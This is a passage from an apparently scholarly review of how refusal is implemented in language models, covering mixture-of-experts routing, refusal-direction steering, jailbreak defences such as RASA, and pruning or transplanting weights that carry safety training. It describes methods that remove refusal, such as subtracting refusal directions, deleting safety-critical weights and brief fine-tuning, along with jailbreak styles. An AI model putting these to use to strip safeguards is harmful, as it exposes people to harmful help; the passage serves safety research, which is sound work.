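Because the router reads the residual stream, any change to a token's state can also change its route. If two experts score 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change is enough to swap their order. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to Mixtral's internal state had more effect on its behaviour when tokens kept their original routes.

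### The case for a safety route

The hypothesis is that a safety-trained model refuses because its routers send harmful requests to particular experts. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, cite earlier studies in which silencing certain experts made models less safe. They also fine-tuned three models, either on harmless data or on a mixture that included 500 harmful examples, and measured how far the routing of harmful requests moved from its original pattern. As training went on, the routing moved further and the share of unsafe replies rose, even when the data was harmless.

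Routing changes and unsafe replies can both increase during fine-tuning, and would then correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the routing of harmful requests. Fine-tuning OLMoE on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples had raised its rate of unsafe replies to 62 percent. With the penalty, the rate was 5 percent. In five larger models, the rate was 67 to 84 percent without the penalty and 2 to 8 percent with it.

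This makes the penalty a good defence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the route. Unless training changes the router itself, the router's scores are a fixed function of the state, so the easiest way to preserve the scores is to preserve the state. Penalising changes to the scores in every layer may therefore protect the information about harm that the attention layers and experts use, and the stable route may be only a by-product.

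### Routing on harmful and harmless prompts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded which expert scored highest in each layer for the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts scored highest about equally often on both kinds of prompt, while a few scored highest much more often on one kind. Mixtral showed no such small group.

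Marbut and colleagues summarised the pattern with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. With no system prompt, entropy was 1.42 in GPT-OSS, 1.66 in OLMoE and 3.17 in Mixtral. They suggest that each of Mixtral's eight large experts has to serve many purposes, whereas in a model with 32 or 64 smaller experts, some can specialise. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, data and training.

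Much of the concentration disappears when the count includes every expert that runs, not just the top-ranked one. Entropy then rises to 2.20 in GPT-OSS and 2.80 in OLMoE, and stays at 3.15 in Mixtral. In GPT-OSS, the four chosen experts hold only 15 percent of the router's probability, compared with 12.5 percent if it were split evenly over all 32 experts. The top expert has 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. An expert can therefore look like a safety expert because it moves from second place to first on harmful prompts, even though the same four experts still run.

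### How much of refusal steering the experts account for

Marbut and colleagues then tried to suppress refusal in two ways. First, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the whole residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues had done in dense models, and subtracted it. Second, they computed directions from the output of one expert, or of all the experts in a layer, and subtracted those in proportion to the router's weights. If the experts supply the refusal signal, the second method should work nearly as well as the first.

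The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three system prompts. "Same place" means the layer and token position where the whole-stream direction worked best, and "best place" means the search could choose a different place.

| Source of the direction | GPT-OSS 20B | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Whole residual stream | 81% | 82% | 92% |
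| One expert, best place | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| All experts in a layer, best place | 55% | 68% | 78% |
| One expert, same place | 38% | 18% | 90% |
| All experts in a layer, same place | 57% | 32% | 71% |

Marbut and colleagues report that the expert directions recovered 78 percent of the whole-stream effect at the best place and 54 to 61 percent at the same place. These figures include requests that the models already answered without modification, so doing nothing would score 27 percent on average. Subtracting the unmodified rates lowers the estimates to about 72 percent at the best place and 45 to 48 percent at the same place. Much of the shortfall comes from Mixtral, where a single expert's direction at the same place produced no more answers than leaving the model unmodified.

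The result also depends on whether effectiveness is measured by refusal rate or harmful compliance. With one expert's direction at the same place, GPT-OSS refused only 3 percent of requests, compared with 9 percent with the whole stream's direction. But with one expert's direction, 59 percent of replies neither refused nor answered, and many of these were incoherent or contained fragments of the model's reasoning about the request. One expert's direction was less than half as effective as the whole stream's at producing harmful compliance.

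Marbut and colleagues attribute the gap between expert and whole-stream directions to a refusal signal outside the experts, perhaps in attention. But the whole stream at layer 15 also contains the output of the experts in layers 1 to 14. A signal that bypasses one layer's experts may still have come from earlier ones, so the gap does not isolate attention's contribution.

A successful expert direction also doesn't show that the expert normally takes part in refusal. To get enough data, the researchers made every expert process every token, including tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere. An expert that receives clearly different states for harmful and harmless prompts will usually produce different outputs for them, and that difference may give a usable direction even if the expert rarely runs on harmful requests.

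The study did not hold routing fixed during steering, so it did not measure how much of the effect was due to changes in routing. It also tested whether routing differences help identify effective steering directions. In GPT-OSS, they did. With no system prompt, directions from experts with large routing differences produced answers 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12 percent for directions from randomly chosen experts. OLMoE showed no reliable difference, and in Mixtral, directions from random experts produced answers more often under both safety-related system prompts.

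Those system prompts appeared to move refusal away from the experts. At the same place, average recovery fell from 76 percent without a system prompt to about 49 percent with one, though subtracting the unmodified answer rates removes about half of that drop. Marbut and colleagues propose that experts hold the refusals learned in training, while attention carries refusals that follow from instructions in the prompt. This would help explain why an edited Llama 2 still responded to a safety instruction, but nobody has tested it by isolating attention.

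### Refusing and complying along similar routes

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as intent. Suppose one expert handles chemistry, and chemistry comes up in 30 percent of the harmful prompts and 5 percent of the harmless ones. That expert will run far more often on the harmful prompts even if it has no role in refusal. Conversely, an expert may run on every prompt but write a refusal signal only when the incoming state indicates harm. Comparing how often experts run on the two sets of prompts would not detect it.

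Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, ran three diagnostic tests that separate subject from behaviour. In one, they gave a model a harmful request followed by a reply they supplied, either a refusal or a compliant answer. They averaged the router's weights over the reply's tokens, took the eight highest-ranked experts in each layer, and counted how many the two replies shared. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

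| Model | Shared experts of 8, refusal and compliance, same request | Shared experts of 8, refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Routing changed more between different requests than between refusal and compliance on the same request. In Qwen3, the two comparisons differed only slightly in expert overlap, but more clearly in the divergence between full sets of routing weights (0.014 for the same request and 0.349 for different ones, where 0 means identical weights).

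The other tests measured routing over the prompt. Adding text that made a model refuse harmless coding or translation requests changed the routing by at most 0.035 on the divergence measure, while switching between coding and translation changed it by 0.338. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, for example turning a plan to ruin a city into a plan to build a beautiful one. The divergence within these pairs was 0.101, compared with 0.236 between random harmful requests and 0.228 between random harmless ones. The paper lists only seven pairs, and some of the rewrites slightly change the subject as well as the intent.

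These results are evidence against a separate set of experts for writing refusals, but weaker evidence about the decision to refuse. When a refusal and a compliant reply follow the same request, the routing over the request must be identical, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. If the model decides whether to refuse while it reads the request, this test would miss it. Averaging over many tokens could also hide a brief change in routing at the one or two positions that matter. The rewritten pairs do cover the prompt, and the routing change there was more than two-fifths as large as between unrelated requests. That is too large to dismiss, although the changed words alone might explain it.

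### Repairing experts and holding the route steady

The most direct causal evidence comes from a defence against jailbreaks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call their method RASA. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim: a plain version that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the method computes

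$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{expert runs} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{expert runs} \mid \text{plain})$$

An expert that runs on 40 percent of disguised prompts and 10 percent of plain ones scores 0.3. In RASA, Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the highest-scoring experts, which run unusually often on successful jailbreaks, whereas Kim and colleagues use the term for experts that support refusal.

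Training then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the disguised prompts. The other freezes the experts and trains the router to give disguised prompts the same average routing as their plain versions, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{disguised}}\big)$$

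Here $\bar p^{(l)}$ is the average routing distribution in layer $l$. The separation is meant to prevent what Liang and colleagues call an alignment shortcut. In this shortcut, ordinary training lowers the rate of harmful answers by routing disguised prompts towards experts that already refuse, while leaving the other experts unchanged.

The next table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that did not get harmful help, according to a language-model judge, after training on three kinds of jailbreak together.

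| Model | Scrambled text | Nested fiction | Persuasion | Refuses harmless, XSTest | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% | 62% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 92% |

A second judge gave slightly lower figures for OLMoE, from 93 to 96 percent. Mixtral reached at least 97 percent. The main drawback is unnecessary refusal, which rose almost fivefold in Qwen3. The method takes little computation. Finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one high-end processor for OLMoE and 1.5 hours for Qwen3, and each of three training rounds took under 10 minutes on four such processors. The method also needs successful jailbreaks and a model that already refuses the plain requests. An extended version still failed about half the time against an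 automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation.

Training on one kind of jailbreak gives a more revealing comparison. These figures are for OLMoE after training on scrambled text alone.

| Weights trained | Scrambled text | Nested fiction | Persuasion | Refuses harmless, XSTest | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASA's selected experts, plus the router | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 66% |
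| Equally many random experts, plus the router | 100% | 96% | 84% | 34% | 73% |
| All weights | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% | 19% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights protected against every jailbreak tested, but it made the model refuse most requests and lose most of its mathematical ability. Safety training usually includes harmless requests to prevent this, and the paper mentions none, so the baseline may be unusually weak. Training randomly chosen experts taught the model to refuse the scrambled text just as well as training the selected ones did. It also generalized far better to other jailbreaks, but caused more unnecessary refusals. Careful selection therefore makes the repair narrower, but it doesn't show that refusal could be fixed only in the selected experts.

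In OLMoE, 86 to 96 percent of those experts were in the first four of 16 layers, and the selection varied from batch to batch. Early layers respond strongly to individual words, so the experts' location also suggests that the score may mostly reflect the unusual form of a disguised prompt.

### Putting the old routes back

Liang and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning had taken the shortcut by recording the original OLMoE's routes on jailbreak prompts, then forcing the fine-tuned models to use those routes on the same prompts.

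| Jailbreak | Original model | All weights trained, own routes | All weights trained, old routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested fiction | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The fully fine-tuned model lost more than half of its safety gain on each kind of jailbreak, and Mixtral showed a similar drop. Broken text probably doesn't explain these drops, because the judge would normally rate it harmless. The drops are good evidence that changed routes can become part of how a model refuses.

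The comparison with full fine-tuning favors RASA. RASA trains its experts under frozen routing and ends with routes close to the original, so restoring the original routes changes little. Full fine-tuning moved the routing distribution five to nine times as far and adapted every expert to the new routes. Forcing the original routes on that model sends tokens to experts trained for different input, which could weaken refusal even if the experts had learned to refuse.

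A further test has a similar weakness. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut RASA's safety from 100 to 31 percent, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left it at 92 percent. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones already had their original weights. The result confirms that the repair is in the experts RASA trained. Copying the repaired experts into the original model is more informative. It raised safety from 10 to 74 percent with the old router still in place, so changing the experts can restore much of the refusal without changing the router.

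The opposite experiment is the strongest evidence against a safety route. Liang and colleagues trained only OLMoE's router to send disguised prompts along the average routes of their refused plain versions. The model then responded safely to about 18 percent of scrambled-text prompts and 8 percent of nested-fiction prompts, no better than the original model. Jailbreak prompts were still usually answered even when they followed roughly the same routes as refused ones. The training matched only average routes, so matching each token's route might have improved safety.

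### Route, experts or attention

On this evidence, the route alone rarely decides whether a model refuses. In OLMoE, the expert weights matter more, since repairing only the experts restored refusal and using a new router without repaired experts did not. In both OLMoE and GPT-OSS, the experts' outputs also contain directions that strongly affect refusal. The hypothesis of a safety route fits GPT-OSS best, because it is the only model where routing differences helped to find those directions. Even there, a strict version of the hypothesis is unlikely, because the routing weights are nearly equal and refusals and compliant replies take similar routes.

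Mixtral looks different because it has no small group of experts that runs more often on harmful prompts, and because the experts' output explained little of the effect at the layer where steering worked best. The rest of the signal must already have been in the residual stream or have come from that layer's attention. Siu and colleagues found that attention supplied most of the refusal signal in dense models, and mixture-of-experts models, like dense ones, apply the same attention weights to every token. Attention is therefore a plausible source of the signal in all three models, but no experiment has measured its share in any of them. The largest current mixture-of-experts systems also remain untested.

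Researchers could test directly, without any training, whether the route through the experts can cause refusal. They would record the routes used for harmful requests, force the unmodified model to use them on closely matched harmless requests, and check whether it starts to refuse. As a control, they would also force routes from unrelated harmless requests, because forcing any route disturbs the computation somewhat.

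## Pruning and transplanting the weights that carry refusal

Liang and colleagues restored much of OLMoE's refusal by copying a few retrained experts into the original model. In similar tests on dense models, researchers compare the weights before and after safety training, delete some of them, or move them into a model that never had the training. The weights that changed during training can differ from those that deletion shows are necessary for refusal, because refusal also depends on weights that safety training did not change, such as those used to process the meaning of the request.

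### Toxic neurons that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* is an early account of what preference training does to a model's weights, though it concerns toxic language rather than refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model with no assistant training, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same text.

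The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the MLP, the input weights $k_i$ determine how strongly neuron $i$ responds to it, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments and looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one such vector from the model's last-layer state lowered the average toxicity of its continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

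Preference training lowered the score further, to 0.208, and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3. The trained model continued the opening "You are such a piece of" with "work". The toxic neurons still had almost the same weights, and every parameter vector or matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the state reaching these neurons had changed, and it now activated them less.

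Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many earlier neurons. Most of those neurons were nearly inactive, with small negative activations, so a change to a neuron's output vector $v_i$ moved the state in the opposite direction. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training adds 0.02 to $v_i$ along some direction, the state moves by −0.002 along that direction, and a thousand such neurons move it by −2.

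To check this account, the researchers enlarged the input weights of seven toxic neurons to make the neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458 and perplexity did not rise, so the model had kept its ability to write toxic text through training. The test is weaker evidence that training worked by making those particular neurons less active, because the same change might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

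Later in 2024, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, a group that included Lee, tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took each model before preference training and set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average level seen after training. If preference training reduced toxicity only by quieting those neurons, this change should have reduced it as much as the full training did.

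| Model | Toxicity before training | After training | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from those in the earlier paper because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers. The results confirm, in GPT-2 and three larger models, that preference training changes the weights very little and spreads its effect widely. They also show that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. Between 52 and 58 percent of all MLP neurons moved the state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was the net effect.

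Neither study measured refusal. Replacing an insult with a milder word may take a much simpler change than recognising a harmful request and declining it.

### A change that responds to unsafe requests

A small, widely spread change could still affect some inputs far more than others. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, proposed that safety training adds a change to the MLP weights that acts mainly on unsafe inputs. If $W$ is a weight matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change, the trained layer computes

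$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

Suppose $\Delta W$ responds only to the second entry of $x$. An unsafe request with state (1, 2) produces a large extra output. A harmless request with state (2, 0) produces none, so the layer's output stays the same as before. A jailbreak that turns the unsafe state into (1, 0.1) removes most of the extra output.

Jain and colleagues tested this in a small transformer they trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each input paired an operation with something to operate on, to mimic real requests whose safety depends on the combination. For example, asking how to design a bomb is unsafe, but asking how to design a cycle or asking for the history of bombs is harmless. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a single empty token, which stood for a refusal.

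In the last two layers, the weight change $\Delta W$ responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original weights did not write to, and this separated unsafe inputs from safe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced states close to those of safe inputs and barely activated $\Delta W$. One direction came to account for nearly 62 percent of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12 percent among safe ones. This direction resembles the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

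The best causal evidence comes from scaling the weight change $\Delta W$, which the researchers did by replacing $W$ with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and varying $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. In the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, raising $\alpha$ above 1 improved resistance to jailbreaks and preserved performance on safe inputs.

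The evidence from real models is weaker. Jain and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found similar clusters of safe and unsafe requests. But a chat model has also learned to follow instructions, so it differs from its base model in more than safety training. The small transformer had already learned to follow instructions before its safety training, so its $\Delta W$ isolates the safety change much better.

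Later work provides only indirect evidence about the proposal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes jailbreaks that weakened the model's refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. These jailbreaks fit the proposal only partly, because the state they left the model in did not fully resemble a safe one.

### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that Llama 2 chat models need for refusal but not for general ability. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ on a given text would change if that weight were zero:

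$$I(w) = \left|\, w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|$$

They averaged this score over refusals of harmful requests, and separately over ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores eliminated refusal, but it also cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six language tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is below the score of about 0.375 expected from random guessing. Writing a refusal takes grammar and comprehension, so many of the weights that matter most for refusal also matter for other tasks.

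Wei and colleagues therefore classed a weight as safety-critical only if it ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary text. For example, if weight A scores 9 on refusals and 8 on ordinary text, while weight B scores 6 and 1, only B qualifies, even though A matters more for refusal.

They also split each weight matrix into simple parts called ranks, each of which writes along a single direction. From these ranks, they isolated the output that mattered for refusals and was perpendicular to the output that mattered for ordinary text.

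The safety-critical set came to about 3 percent of the weights, or 2.5 percent of the ranks. Deleting it raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from about zero to more than 90 percent. When ranks were deleted from the 7B model in one test, that share was 71 percent in normal use and above 90 percent in two adversarial tests, while accuracy was still 0.58. Deleting individual weights reduced accuracy more in some cases, and the paper reports only that it stayed above 0.5. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. The study counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so these figures don't show how often the models gave harmful help.

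Wei and colleagues ranked the weights separately within each row of each matrix, so the "sparse" set they selected is spread across the network. Three percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is also still about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues call individual weights "neurons", so their percentages are not comparable with the 50 MLP neurons that Liu and colleagues removed from Qwen3-4B.

Safety and general ability overlapped less in the MLPs than in attention, so the safety-critical weights are easier to isolate in the MLPs. Probes on more than half of the attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate probes always gave a worse trade-off between lost refusal and lost ability than deleting the isolated weights. Here too, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what refusal depends on.

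Wei and colleagues then froze the most safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the others on harmless instructions. After training on 10 examples, the model failed to refuse 53 percent of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 23 percent with two-thirds of its weights frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Refusal mostly disappeared even though many of the weights it had depended on were unchanged. Fine-tuning the other weights can change the inputs to the frozen ones, much as GPT-2 learned to avoid activating its toxic neurons.

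### Deleting the ability to give harmful help

Two years later, some of the same researchers pruned for the opposite purpose. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support harmful answers but not ordinary ones. Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. Deleting random weights of similar size did not.

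Pruning left most ordinary benchmark scores largely intact, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused harmless requests more often. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so the extra refusals do not explain the result.

In the experiments, refusal and the ability to give harmful help depended on mostly different weights, and damaging either one left the other largely intact. The weights for refusal lay within a short run of consecutive layers, while those for harmful answers were spread more widely. A pruned model could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of its reply to stop it from refusing.

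These results partly revise the finding from GPT-2, where training seemed to leave the mechanism that produces toxic text almost unchanged. Harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, this separation extended beyond refusal only from the preference-training stage onwards. Safety training may therefore change which weights harmful answers depend on, besides teaching the model to refuse. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish this from the effect of more training in general. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which shows that the underlying knowledge mostly survived.

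Researchers still disagree about how cleanly safety separates from other abilities. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ponkshe and colleagues that found no linear subspaces in the weights that could be cleanly separated out for safety. That result is hard to reconcile with the neat division Jain and colleagues reported in a small transformer.

### Moving weights into an unaligned model

Deleting a weight can stop refusal even if safety training never changed that weight. Transplanting avoids this problem, because exchanging a weight that is identical in both models does nothing. In August 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment* reported transplants between two pairs of models. The researchers replaced a chosen set of weights $S$ in an unaligned model with the corresponding weights from a safety-trained one:

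$$\theta_i^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{\text{aligned}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ \theta_i^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The base model in the first pair is a 28-layer reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen. Its aligned counterpart, RealSafe-R1-7B, was trained further on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair is the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on a public safety dataset. The table shows how many of 30 harmful requests each hybrid refused.

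| Model pair and test | Attention weights | MLP weights | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

The researchers kept only requests that the aligned model refused and the base model answered, so these counts are not ordinary refusal rates. If both models repeated their earlier behaviour, the base model would score 0 and the aligned model 30. A count of 19 means that the transplant reproduced 19 of the 30 differences between the models. The counts don't cover requests that both models refuse or both answer.

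MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every test. A larger test on the Qwen pair showed a bigger difference, with 61 refusals out of 100 for the MLP weights and 8 for the attention weights. But the MLP transplants also moved more weights, because MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen model and about four times as many in the Llama model. On AdvBench, the Qwen MLPs transferred 2.7 times as many refusals as attention, which is less than the sevenfold difference in the number of weights. Transplanting equal numbers of weights, or changing the weights by an equal amount, would make the comparison fairer.

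Attention can also matter in combination with the MLPs. In the Llama pair, the complete aligned model refused all 30 SGXSTest prompts. Transplanting only its MLP weights transferred 4 of those refusals, and transplanting only its attention weights transferred none. The other 26 must have needed changes to both sets of weights, or to weights outside them, such as the token vectors.

The two Llama models may also have started from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The aligned model started from the instruct version, but the study describes the recipient only as Llama 3.1 8B, the name of the version without instruction training. If that was the recipient, the transplanted weights also carried Meta's instruction and safety training, and the Llama results would show where post-training as a whole has its effect.

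### The evidence for layers 8 to 11

The researchers next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and transplanted them one at a time. They then built larger transplants by adding, at each step, the block that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11, counted from zero, came first in all six searches. The margins were very small:

| Model pair and test | Refusals with layers 8–11 | Refusals with the best other block |
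|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 of 30 | 6 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 of 30 | 3 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 of 30 | 9 |
| Qwen, larger test | 13 of 100 | 11 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 of 30 | 1 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 of 30 | 0 |

The block never led by more than one refusal in the six main tests. The researchers broke the two ties by choosing the block that gave more safe replies that were not refusals. The same block is unlikely to come first six times by chance, but three tests on one pair of models are not independent, and most of these differences could disappear on a second run.

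The study's results give an idea of how large the random variation is. The researchers used each search order to test refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench. Once all seven Qwen blocks are in place, the three orders produce identical hybrids, yet these refused 3, 3 and 6 of the 30 requests. The models choose words partly at random, so some refusals may appear without any effect from the transplant. The study reports no second run of the unmodified base model to measure this.

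The tests on half the network are also evidence against refusal being strongly concentrated in these layers. In the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 are in the first half, but on the larger test the second half transferred 44 refusals and the first half transferred 24. The Llama results fit the claim better, since nearly all the refusals came from the first half. Overall, layers 8 to 11 more likely make a modest contribution to refusal than serve as a special site for it.

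### When more aligned weights mean fewer refusals

In five of the six searches, the number of refusals fell at least once as more aligned blocks were transplanted. The next table shows three of those searches and the larger test.

| Blocks transplanted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt (of 30) | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| Qwen, larger test (of 100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | – |
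| Llama, TwinPrompt (of 30) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest (of 30) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Some of these falls may result from how the search was done. At each step, the researchers kept the block that scored best on the same prompts they used for the reported results, which favours lucky scores. The last step involved no choice, so its score had no such advantage. The fall from 64 to 61 in the larger test could easily be due to chance, but the falls from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4 are harder to attribute to chance.

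If the fall is real, two things could explain it. Safety training adjusted all the blocks together, so an aligned block may work poorly when the layers before it come from another model. Siu and colleagues also found MLPs that write against the refusal direction, and adding one of these could weaken the refusal produced by the other blocks.

Comparing single-block transplants with the complete MLP transplant gives better evidence that the blocks interact. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, transplanting the eight blocks separately produced 3 refusals in total, and transplanting them together produced 21. A block, like a single attention head, may contribute to refusal without changing the count on its own, so refusal counts are a poor way to rank blocks.

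The transplants also carried over mistaken refusals. The researchers collected harmless requests that the aligned Qwen model refused and the base model answered. In the larger test, the MLP transplant reproduced 33 of 100 such refusals, while the attention transplant reproduced 2. The six-block version reproduced 23 and still refused 64 harmful requests, so it was somewhat more selective than the full transplant. For the Llama pair, only five harmless TwinPrompt requests met the selection rule. The hybrid refused none of them, but five requests are too few to show that the transfer avoids mistaken refusals.

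### Weights that transfer refusal and weights that sustain it

A successful transplant shows that the chosen weights are enough to produce refusal in that base model, but not that the aligned model would stop refusing without them. Suppose seven aligned blocks each add one unit to the refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total reaches five. Any five blocks are then enough to transfer refusal. But the aligned model has all seven, so it keeps refusing if any two return to their original weights. A search would still rank one block first and leave two out, even though all seven contribute equally.

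To test whether the aligned model needs a set of weights to refuse, a researcher has to do the opposite and replace those weights with the base model's. The attention transplant nearly does this for the MLPs, because it combines the aligned model's attention with the base model's MLPs. These hybrids reproduced at most 10 of 30 refusals, so most refusals on the selected requests depended on the MLP changes.

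By the same reasoning, the MLP transplant shows that without its attention changes, the aligned model lost between 3 and 26 of its 30 refusals, depending on the test. Some refusals therefore needed the attention changes too, even though transplanting those changes alone transferred few or no refusals.

The study reports no such test for layers 8 to 11. The search always chose that block first, so every larger transplant in the searches contained it. No reported hybrid combines the original layers 8 to 11 with all the other aligned MLP blocks.

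Transplants also cannot identify weights that refusal depends on if those weights are the same in both models. During pretraining, the base model learned to read, write and probably recognise many kinds of harm, and the transplanted weights rely on those abilities. If safety training left the weights used to recognise harm unchanged, deleting them could stop the aligned model from refusing, but swapping them between the two models would change nothing.

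## Training refusal to survive changed computation

When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that refusal depended on most, fine-tuning the other weights still removed most refusals. Protecting particular weights is therefore not enough, so several groups have tried to train models that keep refusing when part of their computation changes. Random-depth training, SafeDepth and expert repair do this for loops, skipped layers and experts. In ordinary dense models, researchers have mostly tried to keep the model refusing when it loses its refusal direction or the usual opening words of its reply.

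### Why a small update can be enough

A company that adapts a chat model to medicine or finance may unintentionally weaken its refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a little harmful training data can sharply reduce refusal and that even entirely harmless data can erode it. The paper also compares Llama 2 7B chat with a version fine-tuned on medical text. On harmful requests, the examined layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller in the medical model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to that layer's own weights.

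An update like this can leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining intact. If refusal depends on one narrow signal, a small change may lower that signal below the refusal threshold for many requests.

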